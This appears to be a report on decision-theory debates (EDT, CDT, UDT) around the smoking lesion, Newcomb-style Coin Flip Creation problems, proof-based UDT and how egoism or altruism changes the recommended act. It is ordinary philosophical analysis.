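Demski says that updateless reasoning doesn't change the result. In his version of updateless EDT, the agent chooses its policy as soon as it comes into existence. A newly built smoke-lover already has its utility function in its decision module, and its epistemic module has the same limited information it will have when it acts, because the agent observes nothing relevant in between. Choosing a policy at the start is therefore the same problem as choosing an act later. Updateless EDT and ordinary EDT agree here, and both refrain nearly all the time.

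That conclusion depends on how far back the agent can go. Imagine a planner who sets a rule for both types before the factory has given any robot its utility function. The planner's choice of rule is no evidence about any particular robot's type, because the same rule goes to all of them. Half the robots will die under every rule, so the planner can evaluate rules evidentially and still get the following values:

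| Rule | Smoke-lovers | Other robots | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody smokes | −100 | 0 | −50 |
| Everybody smokes | −90 | −1 | −45.5 |
| Only smoke-lovers smoke | −90 | 0 | −45 |

The planner lets the smoke-lovers smoke, as CDT would, but uses no causal reasoning. Demski's claim that "we really need CDT for this one" therefore holds for a robot that starts with its own desires, but not for a planner who starts before anyone has desires.

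The averages assume that a unit of utility counts the same for a smoke-lover as for the other robots. Nothing in the robots' choices supports this assumption, since multiplying all the other robots' utilities by 100 would leave their choices unchanged. Universal smoking would then average −95, well below universal refraining at −50. Letting only smoke-lovers smoke would still come first, at −45, because each type would do what is best for it. The planner needs a common scale to choose between everybody smoking and nobody smoking, but not to rank both below letting only smoke-lovers smoke.

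It is less clear that a robot could adopt the planner's rule for itself. One commenter thought it could, if its policy were a program that could consult a "utility oracle", a component that returns the robot's true utility function. Both types could then turn themselves into CDT agents, and the smoke-lovers would smoke. The commenter admitted that worse equilibria would also exist.

According to one reply, non-smoke-lovers would have a reason not to switch, because they don't know that they are non-smoke-lovers. As far as such a robot can tell, there is a 50% chance that the oracle will report a love of smoking. Its CDT successor would then smoke, which the robot's present utility function counts as a loss of 1. So it values switching at −50.5 and staying at −50. A smoke-lover, making the same calculation with its own utility function, values switching at −45. Only smoke-lovers want to switch,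 so switching becomes evidence of being a smoke-lover, just as smoking was. In equilibrium, smoke-lovers switch only 1.25 times as often as robots that switch at random.

A non-smoke-lover could avoid the loss by writing its successor's utility function by hand, as one that gives no value to smoking. But writing the function down would reveal which utility function the robot has. The commenter who had proposed the oracle conceded this. The planner avoids the problem only because it chooses for both types and has neither type's desires. A robot that cared about both types equally could choose as the planner does, but Demski's robots care only about their own payoffs.

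### A case in which CDT does worse

The best reply to Demski came from Johannes Treutlein, who thought that ignorance of one's own utility function could cause problems for CDT just as easily. (Part of his exchange with Demski appears in *All of Johannes Treutlein's Comments + Replies*.) He kept the hunter and the two types of robot but changed the payoffs. The robots no longer mind being destroyed, and smoking makes a smoke-lover happy for a while and then terribly sick. Smoking is therefore worthwhile only for a smoke-lover that won't live long enough to get sick.

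| | Destroyed | Not destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | +10 | −90 |
| Smoke-lover refrains | 0 | 0 |
| Non-smoke-lover smokes | −100 | −100 |
| Non-smoke-lover refrains | 0 | 0 |

A smoke-lover that follows CDT assigns a 50% probability to being a smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes. It values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and refrains. A smoke-lover that follows EDT reasons that the other type of robot would have no reason to smoke, so if it smokes, it must be a smoke-lover, and the hunter is sure to destroy it before the sickness can affect it. It values smoking at about +10 and smokes. The hunter does destroy every smoke-lover, so smoke-lovers that follow EDT get 10 units and those that follow CDT get nothing.

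EDT's success here is a little less secure than it seems. With random exploration, smoking is worth more than refraining only if at least 90% of smokers are smoke-lovers. A population in which both types smoke only by accident would never reach 90%, so its smoke-lovers would value smoking at −40, as CDT does, and keep refraining. Treutlein's argument leads to the better equilibrium because his robots reason about what the other type would want. Robots that learned only from how often smokers are destroyed might never reach that equilibrium.

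Another commenter defended CDT's verdict by retelling the case with a magic sword. The sword guides a good person to heroic deeds and gives an evil person a lifetime of itching, and people don't know which kind they are. Someone in a mostly evil society should leave the sword alone. According to the commenter, this seems wrong only because a human would feel a warm glow at the thought of heroism and take it as a sign of being good, whereas the robots have no such feelings.

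The sword story supports CDT only if the act itself doesn't count as information. An evil person in the story never has a reason to take the sword, so deciding to take it is as informative as a warm glow. A planner who assigned an act to each type would also side with EDT here, although the planner sided with CDT in Demski's version. Treutlein's robots average 5 units if only smoke-lovers smoke, compared with 0 if nobody does.

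Treutlein traced the trouble to an inconsistency in the robots' arithmetic. A smoke-lover assigns some probability to being the other type, but it then uses its own smoke-loving utility function to value the outcome in which it is the other type. He would normally expect an agent unsure of its desires to value each possibility by the desires it would have in that case:

E[U | a] = P(S₁ | a) × E[U₁ | S₁, a] + P(S₂ | a) × E[U₂ | S₂, a]

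Here S₁ and S₂ are the two types, and U₁ and U₂ are their utility functions. Robots of both types would then calculate the same values and choose the same act. The act would therefore carry no information about type, and EDT and CDT would no longer conflict.

This removes the inconsistency, but the robots would then behave as if they had no access to their utility functions, even for making decisions. In Demski's case, smoking would be worth −45.5 and refraining −50, so every robot would smoke, including those that dislike it. In Treutlein's own case, smoking would be worth −45 and refraining 0, so every robot would refrain, and the smoke-lovers would again miss their 10 units. Their choice would also depend on how one compares the two types' utilities. If smoking lowered a non-smoke-lover's utility by 11 units in Demski's case instead of 1, every robot would refrain.

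Demski called Treutlein's case an "excellent example" and tried to find a rule that handled both it and his own case. He proposed choosing the act with the larger "gain". To find an act's gain, the robot first updates on performing it, then works out how much better that act does than the other would have, keeping the updated probabilities for its type. In Demski's case, smoking has a gain of +10 for a smoke-lover and refraining has a gain of −10, so the smoke-lover smokes.

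Demski thought that the rule would also recommend smoking in the other case, but Treutlein found a mistake in the calculation. If P is the probability of being a smoke-lover given refraining, the gain from refraining is 90 − 100P, which is greater than the gain of 10 from smoking whenever P is below 0.8. With equal numbers of each type, P is at most 0.5, so the rule recommends that smoke-lovers refrain. Demski accepted the correction. Treutlein also noted that the rule closely resembles Ralph Wedgwood's 2013 "Benchmark Theory", and suspected that rules of this kind would lead to intransitive preferences.

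Treutlein's example nearly made Demski abandon CDT, but by October 2017 he had returned to something close to it. Under his new rule, the agent supposes, as evidence, that it will choose a certain act, and then checks whether that act still has the best causal effects. If it does, the agent may choose it. In Demski's original case, only smoking passes the test for a smoke-lover, since smoking adds 10 units whatever the robot believes about its type. In Treutlein's case, both acts pass, because a robot that expects to smoke is sure that it will die, while a robot that expects to refrain thinks it may well live. Demski did not know how to make the robot settle on the better of the two, and he didn't regard the rule as a final solution.

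### How unusual this kind of ignorance is

Demski conceded that his robots were badly designed, but thought they were a fair model of one way people fail to know their own values. He took the case seriously because he thought the purpose of CDT, more generally, is to correct a mistake EDT makes when agents can't condition on everything that goes into their decisions. An ideal agent could always do this, and for such an agent CDT and EDT would agree. Real agents can't always do it, and EDT then treats evidence about a hidden input as a reason to act. CDT prevents this by cutting the connection between the act and that input.

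A commenter extended the first half of this idea, arguing that if an agent has access to its internal states just before it decides, and those states are the only direct causes of the decision, then conditioning on the choice is equivalent to intervening on it. Updateless EDT and updateless CDT would then be identical. This is the tickle defence applied to every internal state instead of just the craving. Someone replied that nobody yet has a good account of the causal diagrams for facts about what a program outputs, so it isn't obvious that a decision's causes always have this structure.

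The same commenter proposed an example of a sensibly designed agent that EDT would mislead. The agent may attempt a mission worth 100 units if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails, and it starts with a 50% chance of success. For 10 units, it can run a calculation that will move this chance to either 1% or 99%. Under CDT, the agent should calculate first, because that is worth 34.5 units, while attempting the mission without calculating is worth −450. The commenter feared that an EDT agent would notice that agents who attempt the mission have usually just calculated a 99% chance of success, and would therefore attempt it without calculating. But an EDT agent conditions on everything it knows, including that it hasn't done the calculation, so it also values such an attempt at −450. The commenter withdrew the example.

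Demski later gave a more everyday case, in which the missing self-knowledge counts against CDT. A football fan can never remember which team he supports, but when he buys a team's mug on impulse, it is nearly always the right one. Suppose there are ten teams, his impulses are right 90% of the time, and the right mug is worth 10 units to him and a wrong one −10. EDT values buying the mug he reaches for at 8 units. CDT ignores what his reaching for it indicates, gives each mug a one-in-ten chance of being right, and values buying it at −8. Most people would tell him to buy the mug because his impulse carries information he should use. The tickle defence uses the same reasoning to conclude that a woman with a craving should smoke.

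## When the common cause fixes how the agent decides

The tickle defence relies on the agent noticing a desire before she acts. If the lesion affects her decision procedure instead, she may have nothing to notice beforehand, because she learns what decision it produces only by using it. Ahmed thought a lesion of this kind would be absurd. Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein have each built a thought experiment around such a lesion, and both expected that people who would smoke in the original problem might prefer EDT's answer in theirs.

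### A gene for two-boxing

Oesterheld introduced the Two-Boxing Gene problem in *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems*. In the problem, a study has found that most people who take both boxes in a certain version of Newcomb's problem have a particular gene, and that people who take one box don't have it. An agent who knows about the study then meets Omega, the predictor. Omega has looked only at her DNA, without simulating her reasoning, and has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she lacks the gene and nothing if she has it.

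Oesterheld presumed that most LessWrong readers would one-box. He asked how the problem differed from the medical ones, since Omega does little more than turn genes into money. He guessed that in the medical cases people tacitly assume the agent has already felt the tickle, so her act gives her no further information.

Dai replied to Oesterheld that UDT's answer depends on why Omega looks at that particular gene. When one UDT agent chooses a policy, she chooses it for all of them, and this affects which genes are correlated with two-boxing. If UDT agents one-box, two-boxing is correlated only with genes that cause a compulsion or produce an unrelated decision procedure. If they two-box, it is also correlated with the genes for UDT.

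Suppose that 600 people in 1,000 have a gene that makes them follow UDT, another 100 have a gene that compels them to take both boxes, and the remaining 300 one-box for other reasons. Omega looks for the most common gene that goes with two-boxing. If UDT recommends two-boxing, Omega will pick the UDT gene, and the 600 will get $1,000 each. If UDT recommends one-boxing, Omega will pick the compulsion gene, and the 600 will get $1,000,000 each. UDT therefore recommends one-boxing. As Treutlein later put it, the genes of UDT agents then amount to an indirect "simulation" of UDT.

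Now suppose that Omega picks a human gene at random in each possible world and rewards everyone who lacks it, and that in the agent's world the chosen gene is correlated with two-boxing. UDT's recommendation doesn't affect Omega's choice of gene, so the same people find a million in the box under either policy, and two-boxing adds $1,000. Dai thought this was the closer match to the medical case he and Oesterheld were discussing, in which a gene causes both throat abscesses and a habit of chewing gum. Nobody selected that gene for its correlation with chewing gum. Oesterheld objected that if Omega chooses at random, the gene correlated with two-boxing will rarely be the one that determines whether the box is full, whereas the gum-chewing gene always causes the abscess.

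Dai's argument assumes that a gene can make someone follow UDT without determining what UDT recommends. If the lesion worked like that, everyone who followed UDT because of it would have it whether or not they smoked, and refraining would only cost them $1,000. Any correlation between the lesion and smoking would result from UDT's recommendation. But a common cause might instead fix the recommendation, by giving the agent whichever decision procedure leads to a certain act.

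### The Coin Flip Creation problem

Treutlein designed such a case in *Did EDT get it right all along?* (2017) because he thought Oesterheld had left the source of the correlation unclear. In his Coin Flip Creation problem, Omega is a perfect predictor and completely trustworthy. It presents the agent with Newcomb's two boxes and tells her that it flipped a coin on the day it created her. If the coin came up heads, Omega made her so that she would one-box in this problem, and it put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If the coin came up tails, Omega made her so that she would two-box, and it left the opaque box empty.

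She now has to choose without knowing how the coin landed or how Omega ensured what she would choose. Omega may have written CDT or EDT into her source code, or added a single hard-coded rule to an otherwise ordinary human brain.

| | Heads, box full | Tails, box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 (never happens) |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,001,000 (never happens) | $1,000 |

For an agent who counts only her own money, three ways of evaluating the options give these values:

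| | One-box | Two-box |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | 1 × $1,000,000 = $1,000,000 | 1 × $1,000 = $1,000 |
| Clean-slate evaluation | 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000 | 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000 |
| Selection evaluation | Heads world only: $1,000,000 | Tails world only: $1,000 |

(An agent who cares equally about the person Omega would have created on the other result has no reason to prefer either act.)

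EDT treats one-boxing as proof that the coin came up heads. Treutlein adds that the link needn't be perfect. If the choice matched the coin with the same probability p on heads and on tails, EDT would favour one-boxing whenever p was above 50.05%.

Clean-slate evaluation ignores the link between the coin and how the agent decides. Treutlein took AlephNeil's account to mean that UDT would two-box, and he thought this was a mistake. When an agent rewrites her own code, that act is as physically determined as anything else about her, so it too can be correlated with the coin. If she reasons that the coin doesn't influence her and takes both boxes, she is in the tails world and the opaque box is empty.

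A commenter who favours functional decision theory saw nothing wrong with that result. The commenter argued that on tails the agent gets $1,000 and had no way to get more, since her decision to two-box didn't cause the coin to land tails. That causal claim is correct, and one-boxers don't dispute it. They say that an agent who doesn't know how the coin landed shouldn't count an outcome that Omega's rule excludes. The clean-slate value of two-boxing includes a payoff of $1,001,000, which nobody in the problem receives.

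Treutlein argued similarly in the discussion that CDT pairs states of the world with acts that the agent would not perform in those states, whereas EDT compares whole histories that are at least consistent. He conceded that this was a weak argument, if it was one at all. Every decision theory has to consider acts that a deterministic agent isn't going to perform.

### Choosing which world to inhabit

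Treutlein was unsure whether AlephNeil had described UDT correctly. He suggested that UDT might instead reason that one-boxing would make it the sort of theory Omega never installs on tails, so tails worlds containing UDT agents would be impossible. This is selection evaluation, which values a policy only in the worlds where an agent with that policy could be found.

Vladimir Nesov developed the idea in a reply to Treutlein. He thinks of a UDT agent as an abstract process that belongs to no particular world. The process controls some events in worlds that run its program and in worlds where somebody reasons about it, as Newcomb's predictor does. On the usual description, the agent works out which events she controls, chooses a strategy by its consequences and then carries it out. But Nesov argues that the way she chooses can change which events she controls. For instance, if she reasons for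 too long, she may no longer control the prediction of a predictor that can follow only simple reasoning.

In the Coin Flip Creation problem, an agent who would decide against the coin doesn't get to face the boxes in that world. Omega arranged matters from the beginning so that somebody else would be there. A procedure that one-boxes is therefore never found in the tails world, and one that two-boxes is never found in the heads world. Nesov concluded that the agent is really choosing which world to inhabit, assuming that she can't randomise or that Omega would punish her for it. (He gave a different answer for an agent who has been told the result.)

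AlephNeil and Nesov agree that the agent is an algorithm whose output is still open, but they disagree about what to hold fixed when the output varies. Clean-slate evaluation holds the coin fixed, so either policy can occur with either result. Selection evaluation holds Omega's rule fixed, so each policy can occur with only one result. McAllister's formula for UDT is compatible with both because it doesn't specify M, the function that links a policy to the history of the world.

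Selection evaluation matches EDT's figures only if the agent averages over the worlds that contain her policy. If she instead starts from the prior and assigns zero to worlds without her procedure, one-boxing is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000 and two-boxing is worth 0.5 × $1,000 = $500. One-boxing still wins, but if the probability of heads were below 1 in 1,001, two-boxing would have the higher value under this method, because a two-boxing procedure would exist so much more often. EDT would still prefer one-boxing and value it at $1,000,000, since it conditions on the agent being there to choose. In the rest of this report, selection evaluation means the average over worlds that contain the agent's policy.

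### What the agent can prove

Another commenter, who had spent years writing UDT out as logical formulas, argued that an egoistic UDT agent would one-box for a simpler reason. The problem description implies that if she one-boxes, the opaque box is full, and according to the commenter, UDT needs only that implication. She doesn't have to prove that the box is full or that she will one-box.

The argument relies on proof-based UDT, which replaces Dai's undefined "mathematical intuition" with a search for proofs. In a simple version, the agent knows her own program, A, and has a formal description of the world that determines her payoff. She then does the following:

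1. For each act and each possible payoff, she searches for a proof that if A returns that act, she receives that payoff. The search covers all proofs up to some maximum length.
2. She compares the payoffs that she has managed to link to acts in this way.
3. She performs the act with the highest one.

In the Coin Flip Creation problem, Omega creates a one-boxer only if the coin lands heads. So if A returns "one-box", the coin landed heads, the opaque box is full and the payoff is $1,000,000. If A returns "two-box", the coin landed tails and the payoff is $1,000. The agent compares these payoffs and one-boxes. She can infer the coin's result from the act it caused because logical implication doesn't have to follow the direction of causation, just as we can infer a fire from its smoke.

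In logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, so once the agent has ruled out an act, she can prove any claim about its payoff. Such proofs are called spurious. Suppose she acts on the first pair of proofs she finds that give a payoff for each act, and these happen to show that two-boxing yields $1,000 and one-boxing yields nothing. She then takes both boxes. Both claims are true, the first because a two-boxer must have been created on tails, and the second only because she doesn't one-box.

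A reliable proof system can contain such a pair of proofs, because finding the pair would make both claims true, and the system can prove this about the agent. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this claim is provable, then it is true" can also prove the claim. A badly designed agent can therefore find a valid proof that leads her to leave a million dollars behind.

One remedy is to add a rule with priority over the others. If the agent finds a proof that she will not perform some act, she immediately performs that act. Her behaviour would then refute the proof, so a sound system can't contain such a proof within the range of her search. The rule also protects her from the bad pair. A proof that one-boxing yields nothing, combined with the genuine proof that it yields $1,000,000, would give a proof that she doesn't one-box. If that proof was short enough for her to find, she would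 one-box. The rule keeps her from knowing her own choice too early. Treutlein made the same point informally, saying that even an agent who knows all her source code has to treat her decision as uncertain while making it.

### Back to the smoking lesion

Treutlein asked the commenter whether one could also prove, in the smoking lesion problem, that someone who refrains can't have the lesion or is less likely to have it. The commenter wouldn't give a definite answer until somebody restated the problem in terms of Omega and specified whose payoffs the agent cared about. Treutlein replied that he had tried to do this with the coin. He suspected that the smoking lesion, once clearly specified, would no longer be an argument against EDT.

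Suppose the lesion fixed people's policies as strictly as the coin does, so that all carriers smoked and no non-carriers did. The proof would then carry over, and smoking would provably imply having the lesion. The agent would still have to average over the chance of cancer, since 1% of carriers escape it and 1% of non-carriers get it. Smoking would be worth $11,000 and refraining $990,000, the same figures as two-boxing and one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Both proof-based UDT and EDT would therefore refrain.

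With the original frequencies, 90% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers smoke, so no such proof exists. Even one exception in a million would rule it out. The agent could still prove what each act guarantees, but choosing on that basis would lead her to smoke. Smoking guarantees her at least $1,000, because she gets the pleasure even if she has cancer, and refraining guarantees her nothing. Similarly, in the Coin Flip Creation problem, an agent who chose by guaranteed payoffs would switch to two-boxing if she knew of a single mistake by Omega, while EDT's expected values would barely change.

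Selection evaluation has a similar problem if "could be found" means only that such an agent is possible. Some carriers refrain and some non-carriers smoke, so each policy is compatible with both states of health. An agent who kept every possible world at its original probability would calculate the clean-slate values, $501,000 for smoking and $500,000 for refraining, and would smoke.

To recover the evidential answer, she has to weight each state by how likely an agent with her policy is to be found in it. Let P(w) be the prior probability of state w, let N(f, w) be the probability that a person in that state has policy f, and let U(f, w) be the average payoff of f there. Then, summing over every w:

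Value of f = Σ P(w) × N(f, w) × U(f, w) ÷ Σ P(w) × N(f, w)

In the Coin Flip Creation problem, N is always 0 or 1. In the smoking lesion problem, N is 0.9 for carriers and 0.1 for non-carriers when the policy is smoking, provided that the lesion works by influencing people's policies. Smoking is worth $11,000 on average to carriers and $991,000 to non-carriers, so the policy is worth

(0.5 × 0.9 × $11,000 + 0.5 × 0.1 × $991,000) ÷ 0.5 = $109,000

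The same calculation gives refraining a value of $892,000. Both values match EDT's original figures because weighted selection evaluation is equivalent to conditioning on a policy, which is what updateless EDT does. By Bayes' theorem, P(w) × N(f, w) divided by its sum over all states is the probability of w given policy f.

Treutlein made this suggestion in his reply to Nesov, without the formula. He guessed that a version of UDT that accounted for how likely it was to be instantiated in each world would follow conditional probabilities. It would then be equivalent to updateless EDT, at least in these cases and possibly in all. He thought this would be a relief, since updateless EDT seems easier to formalise. In the smoking lesion problem, this version of UDT would refrain from smoking whenever a policy of smoking is strong enough evidence of the lesion.

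### When a policy is evidence

One commenter asked Treutlein whether he was really arguing that people should base medical decisions on confounded correlations. Statistics about patients can make a treatment look harmful just because sicker people choose it, and it would be dangerous to follow a theory on which everyone else should avoid the treatment.

Treutlein answered this worry in his exchange with Nesov. A study provides evidence about a UDT agent's genes only if the people in it resemble her in the relevant way. If they followed a different decision theory, or hadn't heard about the results, she would probably smoke. But an EDT agent would smoke too, since after conditioning on everything she knew, she would no longer count herself as one of the people in the study. The two theories would agree either way. Most real medical statistics come from people who weren't reasoning about those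 statistics.

This is a good defence of EDT against the charge of following every correlation, but the smoking lesion problem then needs a stronger assumption, that the figures of 90% and 10% apply to people who know about the lesion, understand the argument and follow the agent's theory. Neal's imagined world, in which everybody knows the facts about the lesion, comes close to meeting this condition, but the ordinary version of the story leaves open whether it is met.

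The evidence can also disappear if the agent knows enough about her code. Treutlein observed that an agent's uncertainty about her own decision is logical, because her code already settles it, while her uncertainty about the coin is empirical. He thought the two didn't seem to coincide, and that timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's predecessor to functional decision theory, would therefore two-box. Omega's rule does connect them, because it matches the code to the coin according to what the code will do. A lesion need not be matched to code in this way. If the agent already knows how common the lesion is among people with exactly her code, as in Dai's early repair of EDT, she learns nothing more about her health by working out what the code recommends, and even updateless EDT smokes. Updateless EDT refrains only if she knows how policies are distributed between carriers and non-carriers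 but not how her own code is distributed between them.

*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* warns that conditional probabilities may be nonsensical when they are conditioned on an act that the agent almost certainly won't perform. The post considers an agent whose estimates depend on bets between traders. A rich trader can bet down the estimated value of an option so that the agent never tries it, and can keep doing this forever. Much as with a spurious proof, the agent avoids the act because of a false belief about it, and so never finds out that the belief is false.

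She could protect herself by occasionally choosing at random, but random choices would weaken the evidence, as they did for Demski's robots. The frequencies have to come from people who choose deliberately under the lesion's influence, and such people may be hard to find once everyone follows the same theory.

Treutlein applied his version of UDT to an example by Nate Soares, in which an agent chooses between a red box and a green one, and choosing green is a sign that gamma rays have hit her. He reasoned that agents who choose green seem to be missing from the worlds without gamma rays, so his version of UDT would choose red. This follows only if the rays determine which policy an agent has, and Treutlein acknowledged that he was assuming something of the kind because the example gave no further facts. If the rays merely override some agents' decisions, as the lesion did with the compelled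 smokers, a policy of choosing green is no evidence of having been hit, and updateless EDT has no reason to avoid green.

### Adding a simulation

Treutlein also described a second version of the Coin Flip Creation problem. Omega flips the coin and creates the agent as before, but it simulates her decision before filling the opaque box, as in Newcomb's original problem. It puts in the million only if the simulated agent one-boxes. The coin still determines what she will do, so agents created on heads one-box and get $1,000,000, and agents created on tails two-box and get $1,000.

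EDT and selection evaluation give the same values as before. Clean-slate evaluation does not:

| | One-box | Two-box | Recommended act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original version, clean slate | $500,000 | $501,000 | Two-box |
| Version with a simulation, clean slate | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | One-box |
| Either version, EDT or selection | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | One-box |

The clean-slate verdict changes for the same reason it differs between the smoking lesion and Newcomb's problem. Rewriting the agent's code to make her one-box after tails would fill the box only if Omega simulated her.

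Treutlein found it confusing that the best act should differ between the two versions when the correlation between choice and payoff is exactly the same. If an agent in front of the boxes didn't know which version she was in, she would learn nothing about her prospects by finding out. An evidential theorist therefore has a strong reason to treat the versions alike, as updateless EDT does.

A defender of clean-slate evaluation can answer that the right act often differs between cases with identical statistics. For example, most people think a smoker has reason to quit if cigarettes cause the cancer, but not if a gene does, as the tobacco companies hypothesized. Treutlein's two versions differ in the same way, since the choice and the money have a common cause in one, while the money depends on a copy of the choice in the other. His doubt will therefore persuade people who already think the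 smoker should quit on either hypothesis. Others can accept that the frequencies are identical and still two-box in the original version.

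## How egoism and altruism change the answer

So far the agent has counted only her own payoff. But the coin in the Coin Flip Creation problem decides which of two possible people will face the boxes, and she may care about what the other one would get. Treutlein raised this in *Did EDT get it right all along?*, distinguishing "copy-egoists", who care only about themselves, from "copy-altruists", who care as much about the agents who would exist if the coin landed the other way as about themselves. He also considered a many-worlds version in which Omega uses a quantum coin, so half of the resulting branches are heads worlds, half are tails worlds, and both kinds of agent really exist.

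Treutlein argued that an egoistic EDT agent one-boxes even with many worlds, because by one-boxing she learns that she is in a heads branch. An altruistic EDT agent with many worlds is indifferent, since half of the agents will find the million whatever she does, and her choice only determines which half she belongs to. He expected an altruistic UDT agent with many worlds to be indifferent too. He thought UDT would presumably two-box if the agent is an egoist with many worlds, or if there is only one world.

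The commenter who had written UDT as logical formulas disagreed and made three points. First, the word "copy" was misleading, because Omega creates different agents on heads and on tails, and plain "egoistic" and "altruistic" would be enough. Second, the number of worlds should make no difference to UDT. Third, egoistic UDT would one-box, while altruistic UDT would be indifferent. Treutlein accepted the first two points and called the third interesting.

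The commenter's position is more consistent. Treutlein expected UDT to two-box because he had clean-slate evaluation in mind. But on a clean slate, two-boxing adds $1,000 in every branch, and an altruist would want that money for her counterparts as much as for herself. She is indifferent only if Omega's rule still holds, so that no policy can put a two-boxer in a heads world. In that case, an egoist has no reason to two-box either.

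### What an altruist can change

Suppose the rule stays in force. Whoever faces the boxes gets $1,000,000 on heads and $1,000 on tails. If the agent's procedure returns "one-box", the person on heads runs it and the person on tails runs something else. If it returns "two-box", the reverse is true. The average payoff over the coin flip is $500,500 in both cases, so an agent who counts both people equally is indifferent.

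Selection evaluation averages only over worlds that contain the agent's policy. This is enough for an agent with nothing at stake in other worlds, but an altruist also cares about the world that doesn't contain her policy. She has to keep both worlds at their prior probabilities and use Omega's rule only to work out who is in each. Dai's algorithm keeps both worlds anyway. It computes the same sum whether the two 50% weights are the chances that a single world turns out one way or the other, or the shares of branches that all exist, so the number of worlds is irrelevant to UDT.

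Most people are neither complete egoists nor complete altruists. Let α be the weight that the agent gives to a dollar for somebody else, so that α is 0 for an egoist and 1 for a full altruist. Then:

Value = own payoff + α × others' payoffs = (1 − α) × own payoff + α × total payoff

In the Coin Flip Creation problem, the total over the two possible people is always $1,001,000. Only the first term can vary. The agent's own payoff is $999,000 higher if she one-boxes, so one-boxing leads by (1 − α) × $999,000. (Each payment has only a 50% chance of being made, which halves the lead in expected value but doesn't change its sign.)

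A full altruist is indifferent, but anyone even slightly less altruistic one-boxes. With α at 0.99, one-boxing still leads by $9,990 before weighting by the coin. Treutlein and Nesov both gave reasons why α might be below 1. Treutlein thought that agents whose decision algorithms had been tampered with would use their money less effectively. Nesov said that the choice wouldn't matter to an altruist who expected her counterpart to manage its funds about as well as she would, but he suspected that the counterpart might follow a crazier decision theory. Both reasons assume that the one-boxer would manage the money better, and a committed two-boxer could say the same about her own side.

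Another commenter objected to Treutlein's case for EDT with a story that fits the altruist well. Three gurus raise orphans, and each teaches a different decision theory. Omega tosses its coin once for each of six children, gets three heads and three tails, and gives each guru one heads child and one tails child. When the children meet the boxes, every heads child takes one box and every tails child takes both, regardless of what they were taught or intended. Each guru's pair receives $1,001,000. The commenter concluded that EDT should not be credited with the heads children's success, because the EDT guru also had a tails child who failed.

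Treutlein replied that if the lessons really changed the children's algorithms, the correlation with the coin would vanish. If the correlation held, Omega must have built the tails children so that the lesson never convinced them. Either way, a guru who cared equally about both pupils would have no reason to prefer one lesson to another while Omega's rule held. The guru's indifference doesn't show what a pupil who cares only about her own money should do. A full altruist takes the point of view of an impartial observer, and Treutlein conceded that the case hardly looks like a decision problem to such an observer, who sees only Omega forcing somebody to pick one act or the other.

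### The lesion when other people count

The same formula applies to the smoking lesion. Suppose that exactly 1,000 of the 2,000 people are carriers and that the lesion influences which policy people adopt. If the agent refrains, she gives up pleasure worth $1,000, but her chance of escaping cancer is 78.4 percentage points higher, which is worth $784,000 to her.

But the number of carriers is fixed. If she is less likely to be one of them, the others are more likely to be. Her refraining lowers her own probability of having the lesion from 90% to 10%, so it raises the expected number of carriers among the other 1,999 people by 0.8. Since the lesion raises the risk of cancer by 98 percentage points, that is 0.784 of an extra cancer, or $784,000 in losses spread among the rest of the population. For an agent who gives each of them a weight of α, refraining leads by

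(1 − α) × $784,000 − $1,000

This assumes that her smoking would add one smoker to the population. If the number of smokers is fixed too, someone else must smoke in her place when she refrains, which gives the others an extra $1,000. Refraining is then better than smoking by (1 − α) × $783,000.

| Weight on other people (α) | Lead of refraining if her smoking adds a smoker | Lead of refraining if someone else refrains in her place |
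|---|---|---|
| 0 | $783,000 | $783,000 |
| 0.5 | $391,000 | $391,500 |
| 0.99 | $6,840 | $7,830 |
| 1 | −$1,000 | $0 |

A full altruist therefore smokes in one case and is indifferent in the other. She never has a reason to refrain, because refraining can't reduce the number of people who get cancer, and in this population it isn't evidence that the number is lower.

If each person's habit depends only on whether that person has the lesion, the answer falls between the two columns. When the agent refrains, there are 0.8 more carriers among the others, and therefore 0.64 more smokers, since carriers are 80 percentage points more likely to smoke. Total smoking falls by 0.36 smokers instead of 1, so a full altruist prefers smoking by $360.

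EDT and UDT agree for a full altruist when the number of carriers is fixed, and neither recommends that she refrain. On the usual account of the smoking lesion, EDT obviously recommends abstaining, and avoiding that recommendation requires a lot of altruism. If her smoking adds a smoker, she smokes only if α is above 783/784, or about 99.87%. Someone who cared half as much about strangers as about herself would be far more generous than most people, but under EDT she would still refrain, by a margin of $391,000.

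### Two kinds of egoist

"Own payoff" in these formulas has meant the payoff of whoever runs the agent's decision procedure. An agent who counts only this payoff is a procedure-egoist. She could instead be a body-egoist, who counts only the payoffs of one particular person, whatever procedure that person runs. In ordinary life both kinds of egoist count the same payoffs, because a person and her way of deciding stay together, but they count different payoffs when a coin or a lesion determines which procedure a person gets.

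UDT assigns utility to complete histories of the world. A history records that one person got a million and another got a thousand, but not which of them is "me". Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, compares two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong". Their creeds are worded identically, but they want different things if they live in different countries. An agent who chooses a policy before she knows her place in the world is like a nationalist who hasn't yet been assigned a country. To state her selfish goal as a function of histories, she has to choose a description to replace "my", and either "whoever runs this procedure" or "the person in this body" will do.

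The two descriptions lead to different choices. Suppose that Omega makes the same body on heads and on tails and varies only how the body decides. That body gets $1,000,000 on heads and $1,000 on tails. The agent's procedure runs in the body on heads if it returns "one-box" and on tails if it returns "two-box", but the body averages $500,500 either way. Under selection, with both worlds kept in the sum, the body-egoist is therefore as indifferent as the altruist. The same is true if Omega makes one person on heads and a different one on tails, because the coin alone determines what each of them gets.

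The same thing happens with the lesion. Suppose a woman called Ann has a 50% prior chance of being a carrier. As a carrier, she would get an average of $10,000 from her slim chance of escaping cancer and $900 from her 90% chance of smoking. As a non-carrier, she would get $990,000 and $100 from the same two sources. Her average across both cases is $500,500. If the lesion governs which procedure Ann has, the output of any one procedure affects only how likely Ann is to be running it. A body-egoist who cares about Ann is therefore indifferent between smoking and refraining. But if she thinks her choice could turn a refraining Ann into a smoking Ann with the same arteries, she gains $1,000 by smoking.

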